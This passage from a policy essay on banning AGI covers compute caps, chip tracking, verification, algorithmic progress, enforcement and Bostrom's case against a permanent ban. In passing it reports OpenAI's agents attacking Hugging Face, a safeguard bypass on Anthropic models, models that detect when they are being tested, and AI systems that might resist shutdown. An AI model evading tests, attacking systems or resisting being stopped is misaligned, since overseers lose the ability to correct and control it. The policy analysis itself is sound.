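Limits on computing power or hacking ability would have been quicker to apply to Astra. OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If those chips ran only as fast as Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's did, they would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP in about two days, so Astra would have exceeded the limits in the MIRI draft and the Sanders and Casar bill. OpenAI had itself classified Astra's hacking ability as "critical", its highest level of danger. A ban on automated AI research would have been harder to apply. OpenAI said other models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, and a court would have had to decide whether supervision is research.

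No public authority was responsible for deciding whether AGI had arrived. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the voluntary American review is not an approval, and that Europe has no check before release.

### Banning something that may already exist

A law passed now that simply forbade the development of AGI would cover a product already on sale if Brockman was right about Astra. If he was wrong, the law would apply only above some higher level that nobody has identified. OpenAI would have a strong incentive to argue in court that Astra fell short of AGI, and prosecutors would quote what its president had told reporters. After the first such case, companies would probably stop calling their systems AGI.

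The legislature could avoid some of this by deciding explicitly what happens to existing models. It could order companies to withdraw them, which would be clear but would take away tools that businesses and researchers depend on. Or it could exempt them, as the 1994 assault weapons ban did for large magazines made before the law took effect, which remained legal to own and sell. But the supply of old magazines is limited, while a company can copy an exempt model as often as it likes and connect it to better software. An exemption would therefore have to limit changes to the model and perhaps the number of copies.

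An exemption also raises the question of how much better a new model may be. Some members of the campaign group PauseAI told Katalina that they want to halt development at its current level, which she found more concrete than a ban on anything that could cause extinction. Under such a halt, legislators would not have to decide whether AGI has arrived, but, as with the 2023 open letter, there would need to be a way to measure which systems are more powerful.

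Another approach is to leave the word AGI out of the law. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recommends asking which advanced capabilities are "socially tolerable and governable" instead of whether AGI is possible. A legislature could then forbid particular abilities, training runs and research without waiting for a verdict on Astra. The Sanders and Casar bill takes this approach in its list of banned abilities.

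One of Katalina's readers argued that governments should start with a definition that is obviously too broad and narrow it as they learn more. Waiting for a better definition leaves less time to act and gives opponents time to organise. The reaction to Astra supports him, since experts who disagree about what AGI means won't all agree on when it has arrived. But by September 2026 a broad definition would have covered products that many people were using, so the companies selling them could recruit their customers to oppose it. That would have been much less of a problem in 2023.

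## Detecting violations and keeping limits effective

To detect violations, most proposals start with the chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them and a great deal of electricity. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding the chips that people already own, and making sure nobody uses the chips under inspection for forbidden training. They compared eight proposals, including Aguirre's and the MIRI draft, and found more kinds of measure for the last task than for either of the others. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

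### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC and ASML dominate two steps of production, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few plants could record each new chip and follow it to a registered data centre. For now, a plant that makes leading AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret.

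Governments know less about the chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI matched only 15% of all 20.2 million chips to specific buildings. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with intelligence services could do better.

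Analysts recognise a large data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this method is reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough power for some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The table compares that limit with the time a site would need to reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP if its chips ran at half their top 8-bit speed. The last column also draws on the judgment of Scher and colleagues.

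| H100 chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Under 3 hours | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | At the limit of reliable satellite detection |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | 100 kW | 4 months | Difficult |
| 16 | 16 kW | 2 years | Very difficult |

Governments can't enforce the cap in Miotti and Wasil's treaty or the MIRI draft with satellites alone, because a site the satellites might miss could exceed it in under two weeks. They would also need sales records, building permits and people willing to talk. Aguirre's much higher cap would be easier to enforce.

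Tracking new chips also makes old ones easier to search for. If no new chips can reach hidden sites, inspectors need to search thoroughly only when the agreement begins, and anyone hiding chips will struggle to replace them.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers, so finding a data centre doesn't show whether its owner is breaking the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check, three that use technology and three that rely on people. The table also lists registries, satellites and inspectors, which other proposals include.

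| Tool | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns advanced chips and where they are | Needs a law more than new technology |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Inspectors on site | Whether a site matches its owner's declaration | Nuclear and chemical treaties already use them |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been doing | Some exist, but not secure enough |
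| Devices that copy data passing between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Needs development |
| Power sensors, with reruns of declared work | Whether a site did more computing than it declared | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Ready |
| Intelligence gathering | Secret sites and projects | In use for other purposes |

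Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Only three would have inspectors rerun declared work. Baker and colleagues think each of their six methods could eventually verify compliance alone, but they expect that violators could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. Their RAND paper also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it offers less reassurance about a cap that 1,000 chips can break in 12 days.

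Researchers have begun to test automatic checks that try to distinguish training workloads from other computing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that Nvidia's chips already report, so the check doesn't slow them down. The test data included 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else. But an owner who controls the chips could falsify the readings.

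*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested whether a chip's power draw, measured by a probe outside the chip, can show what kind of computing it is doing. The researchers recorded 930 five-second samples from one Nvidia H200 running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their detector distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and other computing with 97% accuracy, even on models it hadn't seen before. They also tried four ways of disguising training. For three of them, an improved detector caught at least 99% of attempts without having been trained on that disguise.

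This is encouraging for a single chip, but data centres have thousands. At that accuracy, about 300 of every 10,000 readings would be wrong. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) also found that other work can look like training in power readings. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to send inspectors but a poor one for sanctions or a military strike.

If no check is good enough, inspectors can still confirm that the chips are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think governments can keep declared sites from breaking the rules. Switching off the chips has a serious drawback, because customers lose every service that ran on them.

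Training spread over many sites is harder to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that as this technique improves, it may become hard to exempt even data centres with only hundreds of chips from monitoring. Each additional site also makes monitoring more expensive, which in Gan's model shortens how long two countries will keep a pause.

### How better methods erode a cap

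Even if inspectors enforced a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP perfectly, better methods would make it less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap can achieve what would have taken 10²⁴ × *r*ᵗ FLOP at the start.

| Years under the cap | Equivalent run at the start, if *r* = 3 | Equivalent run at the start, if *r* = 6 |
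|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 6 | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁸ |

Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the cap. A lawful run would match it after about 5.7 years at the threefold annual rate, or about 3.5 years (ln 500 / ln 6) at the sixfold rate.

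The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used data from 2012 to 2023. It measured only pre-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at the sixfold rate by another method. They gave 179 models a capability score *C* based on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

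Here *F* is a model's training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. The average *k* was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, with each family trained by a single recipe. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Reaching the same score a year later therefore takes about one-sixth as much compute, because *e* to the power 0.297/0.168 is about six.

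The result depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly improvement, and the Llama 3.1 family gives a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50, where 1 means no improvement.

Anson Ho, who worked on both studies, gave tenfold as his personal best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecasts about twentyfold for the following year. Its figure also covers post-training, and measures how quickly developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached.

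| Estimate | Yearly factor | Years until a lawful run matches 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Years at the ends of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1 to 50) | 3.5 | Never, or 1.6 |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 2.7 | 9.0, or 1.6 |
| MIRI | 20 (2 to 200) | 2.1 | 9.0, or 1.2 |

The last two ranges are 80% intervals. The uncertainty is large partly because companies seldom publish their training compute, and partly because the estimates assume methods are equally good everywhere. Ho accepts a critic's point that correcting for that assumption could make the rate in the 2024 study up to nine times slower. A government choosing a cap can't count on it lasting either two years or nine.

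Officials could lower the cap as methods improve. After five years at the threefold rate, the cap would have to be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to exclude models better than a 10²⁴ FLOP run could produce on the starting date. At the sixfold rate, it would have to be about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed can perform in five days. Inspectors can't find every computer with one chip, so lowering the cap works only for a while.

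The alternative is to slow the improvement in methods. Research limits would do this partly by reducing the number of people and experiments, and the cap on compute might also help. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, the paper attributes most of the measured progress to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. It concludes that limits on computing power, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress in methods.

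That would help keep a cap effective, but the evidence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters and did not test better data or reinforcement learning. Ho thinks most recent progress may come from better data, which a developer can use without a larger training run. A small model can also learn from the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. The MIRI draft would leave large models in service, so small models would have many to learn from. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body restrict ways of generating data, but nobody would monitor training runs below 10²² FLOP.

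No study shows how much a halt would slow algorithmic progress. If research limits cut the rate from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, it would be about 15 years, instead of 5.7, before a legal training run could match Grok 4's. Even a partly effective limit could therefore be valuable, provided governments can check that others are complying.

### Watching the researchers

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check research limits under an agreement like MIRI's, which Scher helped draft. He cites a study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 that found researchers had developed around half of the new methods in these models with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. The MIRI draft would let anyone own 16 H100s without declaring them, so inspectors would have to watch people as well as chips.

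He considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and academics or small groups working without permission. He thinks the researchers who matter probably number in the tens of thousands.

Organisations likely to do forbidden research would have to declare themselves. Auditors could work inside them full time, as federal inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI tools would check code for forbidden methods, and monitoring software would run on employees' work devices. Researchers would register their plans in advance and submit their results before publication. Five or more employees from different divisions might have to regularly sign statements that nobody was breaking the rules.

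To find secret projects, governments would mainly use intelligence services and whistleblowers. Scher models rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties the agency collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A country could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. His 28 measures also include interviews, searches under international warrants, sting operations and lie detectors, though scientists haven't established that lie detectors are reliable.

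One of the more promising ideas is to review the code for training runs at monitored data centres. A secret team might invent a better method on a few chips, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit. If it used a monitored cluster, inspectors could notice the unfamiliar method and ask where it came from. This check would not catch a team with its own secret large cluster, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem.

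Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence work and signed statements could start soon. Checks on what chips are doing still need significant research, as Baker and colleagues wrote a year earlier. A legal right to inspect may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no state has yet done so.

Scher doesn't claim to know whether the whole system would work. He guesses that making the research illegal would reduce it to between 1% and 10% of its present level, but calls this figure speculative. His main worry for the future is that AI systems will do most AI research themselves. A secret project would then need chips but few skilled employees, so inspectors would have fewer people to interview and fewer people might report it. He also warns that governments could use the same surveillance for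 political repression. Monitoring everyone with relevant skills would be much harder to defend, and easier to abuse, than stationing auditors in a few companies.

### *The Closing Window*

Many of these tools would work better if governments prepared them before they wanted a halt. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) identifies 15 developments, in four groups, that could take away the option to halt, and judges how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who opposed an indefinite pause in 2023.

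| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | None | Losing track of existing chips or new production | Owners defeat the monitoring |
| Training limits | Better methods; new kinds of AI, or models that improve by running for longer | Training spread over many sites; failure of research limits | None |
| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | None | None |
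| Politics | None | Dependence on AI; a world with more rival powers | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

Dangerous models are hard to control because a company may need 10,000 or more chips to train a model but only a few to run it. The leading openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. If a company deleted a dangerous model, other governments would have no way to verify that it had destroyed every copy. Barnett therefore thinks preventing such models is much easier than containing them.

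He gives evidence that several trends are going in the wrong direction. Chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales. In March 2026 the co-founder of a technology company faced charges of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, and in May the United States approved sales of H200 chips to ten Chinese companies. Researchers keep publishing better ways to train models across separate sites. AI companies are also trying to automate their own research. If Amodei is right that this has started to work, one of the most serious changes on Barnett's list may already be under way.

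These examples show that governments are losing some control, but not how much they have left. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise a model that could start a dangerous chain of improvements. He concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear warning. He would start with five things:

- Find existing chips, enforce export controls more strictly, and require new chips to prove their location before they will work.
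- Keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections.
- Pay for research on ways to monitor chips.
- Make AI companies report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their hardware, and protect whistleblowers.
- Exchange information with other governments, above all between the United States and China.

None of these measures would stop anyone from training a model. Barnett says the costs today would be relatively small, which is plausible for research and reporting. Some of his other advice has larger drawbacks. He suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power instead. That would make chips easier to track, but it would also make universities and small firms more dependent on a few large cloud companies.

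### Enforcing a cap and enforcing a ban on AGI

Inspectors can enforce a compute cap by counting chips and hours, and can stop a training run before it reaches the limit. Those measurements are little help in enforcing a ban on AGI itself, because a run that will produce AGI may use the same chips and power as one that won't.

Inspectors would need access to the models themselves, including those trained with little compute. Tests could show that a system has a forbidden ability, but Scher points out that nobody can yet prove that a model lacks one. Some models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Better software around an existing model might produce AGI without a new training run for inspectors to detect.

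Late discovery is also more serious under an AGI ban. Inspectors who catch a company halfway to a compute cap can switch off the chips, but if they learn about an AGI after someone has built it, they must find every copy and can't prove they have succeeded.

Whistleblowers and intelligence services can help enforce either rule, but an AGI ban would depend on them much more, especially against small projects. They may find evidence of a project's purpose, such as messages between managers, that monitoring its power use cannot provide.

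As training methods improve, officials have to keep lowering a cap on computing power if they want it to exclude the same capabilities. The wording of an AGI ban can stay the same, but inspectors have more places to search as AGI takes less computing power to build.

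## How far policy institutes and scholars have examined a full ban

Even if inspectors could enforce a ban on AGI, governments would still have to decide whether they preferred it to the alternatives. They could instead regulate AI companies closely, try to build safe AI before anyone else, or threaten to sabotage a rival's projects. Researchers have compared some of these options with a moratorium, but nearly always with one that ends when AI is safe.

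### A moratorium compared with two other strategies

For the research group Convergence Analysis, SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compared three plans:

- Under Cooperative Development, governments regulate AI and help trustworthy developers stay ahead, so that safe systems can defend against dangerous ones.
- Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of the leading laboratories and tries to build safe AI first.
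- Under a Global Moratorium, countries jointly slow or stop development above a certain level of capability until safeguards are ready.

They write about "transformative AI", meaning AI that could fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. This is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, so the moratorium they discuss would in practice stop AGI. But they distinguish that moratorium from a permanent ban, which they don't assess.

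They took the three plans from published work and conversations with experts, and asked how the best choice depends on how long transformative AI will take to arrive and how hard it is to align, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, today's methods are enough. At 4 to 7, experimental methods would work. At 8 to 10, researchers would need a fundamentally new approach or could not succeed at all.

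| Difficulty of alignment | AI arrives in under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | More than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Mostly Cooperative Development, with stronger oversight | Cooperative Development |
| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially if AI is under 10 years away | Cooperative Development |

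These verdicts are qualitative judgments that assume all three plans are feasible and the reader has no prior preference among them. SammyDMartin and colleagues consider a moratorium the safest of the three and the hardest to achieve. They think almost any government that sees even a few percent risk of extinction would have reason to sign a binding halt, if others could be held to it. But they warn that a failed moratorium could be much worse than none, because it might slow only the most careful developers.

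Governments could make a moratorium easier to adopt by agreeing on it in advance and starting it when a warning sign appears. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* lists possible triggers, including AI that can fully replace human scientists and the first death that an unaligned AI deliberately causes. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed the companies but would not have met the second condition, since nobody died. A trigger based on deaths may therefore come too late.

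The comparison's main weakness is that it treats the difficulty of alignment as known. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy and a 20% chance that it is nearly impossible. A moratorium would delay useful technology by some years if alignment is easy, but a race would kill everyone if it is nearly impossible. The government might reasonably choose a moratorium even though alignment is probably easy. This argument is weaker if the moratorium is likely to become permanent, because a mistaken moratorium would then do much more harm than a few years' delay.

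MIRI advocates a halt, but its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. MIRI favours building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and later using it for a global halt. The halt would last until researchers had "justified confidence" that work could resume without risking catastrophe.

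In its 2026 summary, MIRI adds that a long moratorium would give societies time to prepare for job losses and new weapons. If the moratorium had to stay in place until societies adapted to AI, it could last long after alignment was solved.

### What earlier cases of restraint suggest

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has looked for historical evidence that people can give up a powerful technology. His essay *Paths Untaken*, on Verfassungsblog (2022), describes restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on using it. That is closer to a full ban than anything in the Convergence comparison, and the advanced AI he has in mind includes AGI. He later said he had listed about 160 possible cases of restraint, many of which still needed checking.

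Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because history books focus on the weapons that states built and give little space to those they abandoned. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built.

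The reasons states gave up earlier technologies matter more for AGI than the number of times they did so. Some states worried about danger, had treaty commitments or faced public pressure. Others ran short of money, had bureaucratic disputes or thought the technology wouldn't work. Cancelling a nuclear-powered aircraft because it is expensive and unsafe doesn't show that a government would give up something cheap and useful.

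Even the nuclear cases are only partly encouraging. Countries that abandoned their own bombs did not stop the bomb from existing, and some relied on an ally that had one. An AGI ban has to prevent the first AGI as well as later ones. Teller's bomb is a closer comparison because nobody built it, but states already had smaller bombs that could destroy any city. This suggests a ban on AGI would be easier to keep if weaker AI met most of the same needs.

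Three cases from biology come up often in this debate:

- Recombinant DNA. In 1974 American scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, most of the work resumed under safety rules. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI governance*, lists this as a successful temporary moratorium, alongside a later pause in research on the H5N1 flu virus, but he also includes Asilomar among examples of self-regulation with mixed results.
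- Human cloning. Nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person, decades after scientists cloned a sheep. SammyDMartin and colleagues rank restraint here above restraint on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- Biological weapons. A treaty has banned them since 1975 but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme after joining. Maas's review notes that the Soviet, American, Iraqi and South African programmes, and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, all ran into practical problems.

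Asilomar is a precedent for a pause. The scientists expected to resume their experiments, and no large industry depended on the work. Human cloning is a better precedent for a lasting ban, but a cloned baby would bring its makers little money or military power, whereas companies and governments hope to gain a great deal of both from AGI.

The biological weapons programmes struggled partly because written instructions can't replace practical skill. Training a frontier model also takes skill, but anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it without knowing how its developers made it. The difficulty of building AGI would therefore help enforce a ban only until the first system leaked.

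Maas accepts that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Some abandoned technologies would have needed many years of work with no profitable product along the way, while AI companies already sell products developed on the way to AGI. A single institution often controlled an abandoned project, whereas several companies and countries are competing to build AGI. Public hostility also helped stop some technologies. In 2022 Maas thought such hostility was absent or weaker for AI, but the polls of 2025 and 2026 suggest it has grown.

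In the Verfassungsblog essay, he treats restraint as a backup strategy worth studying, and thinks even people who care most about the distant future might favour permanently giving up some forms of AI if safe alignment looked extremely unlikely. This is one of the few places where a scholar seriously considers a permanent ban, though he doesn't claim that the conditions that would justify one exist.

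### Punishing a breach and stopping a running system

A treaty against AGI would have to restrain private companies, unlike most arms treaties, which mainly bind states. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, a 2025 article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Pearce therefore looks for lessons in the International Criminal Court. The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression.

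Pearce thinks an AI treaty could borrow two of the court's rules. Under complementarity, the court takes a case only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. The court's founding treaty also requires member states to cooperate, for instance by handing over suspects and evidence.

A company might plan a forbidden training run in one country, carry it out in a second and sell the resulting model in a third. Under a similar system, the second country would have the first chance to prosecute. If it only pretended to investigate, an international body could take over and require the other two countries to supply records. Pearce is particularly concerned with the third country. He uses the term "Lax AI Regulation Loophole" for cases where a company breaks the rules in one place and profits in another.

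He acknowledges serious limits to the comparison. The court tries people, not companies, for crimes much graver than exceeding a compute limit. He thinks governments are unlikely to give any international criminal court power over AI. A fine like those in the EU's AI Act seems more realistic to him. For a prohibited system, the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The €35 million figure is about a twelfth of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4.

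Neither the United States nor China belongs to the court, which is an even greater obstacle because a similar body for AI would achieve little without them. Pearce sets this problem aside by assuming that governments have already agreed on a treaty. His examples are limits on compute and data centres meant to keep developers from reaching AGI. He doesn't discuss how long the moratorium should last or how to define AGI.

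*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines who may halt an AI system that is already running. In its opening example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had restored access by 1 July, after training a filter to block the method.

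The government used export controls to do this because no US law gives anyone a general power to stop an AI system. A month later, Hugging Face had to use its own defences to stop the attack by OpenAI's agents, without knowing whose agents they were.

Perez contrasts AI agents with an escalator, where anyone can see that a person is caught in the steps and anyone may press the red stop button. With AI agents, the danger may be hard to recognise, several companies may control parts of the system, and stopping it in one place may leave it running in another. The system might also resist being stopped. Legislators therefore need to decide what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence they need and whose expertise counts.

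Perez used two language models from different laboratories to classify about 1,400 reported incidents and see how often people stop harmful AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. The usual obstacle was a lack of legal authority for economic, social and informational harms, though for physical harms and AI agents it was more often a lack of technical means.

The 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail, since a case where someone stops a system before it does harm may never be reported. The difference between the obstacles is more useful because it suggests that a new law alone would not stop agents.

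Perez reviewed 40 laws and other AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding rules on stopping AI, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could run again. He wants operators to maintain a way to stop an agent at every site where it can be halted. He also wants officials to have emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on.

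A ban on AGI would need these measures, although they would not themselves prohibit it. If inspectors discovered that a laboratory had secretly built AGI, officials would need legal authority over every data centre running a copy and a technical means of shutting each one down. Perez thinks governments need these powers however fast development proceeds.

### Threats of sabotage and an emergency convention

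In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that could stop a rival from building superintelligence without a treaty. They expect that no great power would let a rival gain lasting dominance through AI, so each would spy on the others' projects and threaten to sabotage any that seemed close to succeeding.

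A country might begin with cyberattacks, then disrupt the supply of chips, and as a last resort fire missiles at data centres. To make these threats more stable, governments could say in advance what would provoke them, keep their own AI projects vulnerable to attack, and perhaps share control of off-switches. They would also keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists and hostile states.

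The scheme does not ban AGI. Two countries could both develop it, as long as they advanced at about the same pace and neither tried to use it to dominate the other. Its main attraction is that it doesn't require the rivals to sign anything. But each government has to know roughly how far the other has got. If a rival could make a breakthrough with few chips, or spread its training over many sites, spies might miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a threat.

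Sabotage may also only delay a project, because a rival could rebuild a data centre within months. A country might then have to attack repeatedly, and each attack could lead to war. Equal AI capabilities would not end the competition either, because a country could still pull ahead by letting AI run more of its factories and research. Its rival would then be under pressure to reduce human supervision too.

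Deterrence and a treaty can work together. MIRI's draft agreement would allow similar attacks, but only in response to conduct the treaty forbids. A government deciding whether to attack could then refer to a published limit instead of guessing when its rival was about to become dominant.

A milder alternative is to hold an emergency convention when very rapid AI progress begins. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month once progress crossed a threshold. A panel of experts would decide when that had happened, guided by investment, economic growth and tests of AI ability. Any other country that verifiably paused could send delegates to the convention.

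The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and possible rights for AI systems. If a month wasn't enough, they could extend the pause. They might also decide to ban AGI, but the plan doesn't require it.

A country with a six-month lead would lose little by pausing for a month, and politicians may find it easier to act on a single emergency than on a gradual trend. The convention's weak point is its trigger, because experts could disagree about whether progress had crossed the threshold. In September 2026, Amodei might have told the panel that it had, while other experts would probably have told the panel to wait. Extremely fast progress could also be out of control before the delegates met. The delegates would do better to draft most of the treaties beforehand, because a month is very little time for such talks.

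### The case against never building it

Opponents of a lasting ban argue that people would also die if superintelligence were never built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced many readers to the dangers of superintelligence, makes this case in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). The paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is ordinary ageing and disease.

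His simplest model counts only people alive today. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, *L*₀ the number of years that people can expect to live without it, and *L*₁ the number they can expect if it goes well. Building it gives them an expected (1 − *p*) × *L*₁ years, so it is better than never building it when

*p* < 1 − *L*₀ / *L*₁

Bostrom considers a case in which superintelligence ends ageing and people live for about 1,400 years. If they would otherwise have 40 years left, building superintelligence is worthwhile under his formula at any risk below 97%. The other rows in the table use the same formula with different assumptions.

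| Years left without superintelligence | Years left if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 20% |
| 40 | 80 | 50% |
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 700 | 1,400 | 50% |

The 97% figure therefore depends on a large gain in lifespan that nobody can promise. In the last row, medicine has already extended lives to 700 years without superintelligence, so people have much more to lose. Bostrom grants that the prospect of such medicine could push the best date back, perhaps by as much as 50 years. MIRI and Aguirre would both allow narrow AI for medical research, which might eventually produce such medicine.

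The same reasoning can justify a pause. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose the risk from building superintelligence today is 20%. Counting only deaths, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 19.4%, and a ten-year delay if it lowers it below about 13.7%. A long moratorium is therefore reasonable as long as safety research makes steady progress. But if progress slows, each further year of delay causes more deaths than it prevents, and in this model the moratorium should end even though some danger remains.

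Bostrom favours moving quickly under many settings of his more detailed models, which also include quality of life and greater concern for the worst off. According to Clark's summary of the paper, Bostrom accepts that a pause might make sense at the very end of development, though it would be risky. A pause that late resembles Scott Alexander's surgical pause and differs sharply from MIRI's plan to stop before AGI.

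One objection is that, in the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. The model therefore implies that killing nearly everyone today would be justified if the remaining 3% could live slightly more than 1,300 years. Most people would find this monstrous, which suggests that average years of life are not all that matters.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position AI accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom counts, and he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. His reaction shows that some people reject the gamble Bostrom thinks could be good for them, though it doesn't refute Bostrom's model. A government that allowed superintelligence would be making that choice for everyone.

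*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out future generations. In its introduction on LessWrong, Bostrom says he had planned to study the question from the standpoint of reducing extinction risk for its own sake, but set this aside because the text was already long. A reply on the discussion page, apparently also his, adds that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse overall.

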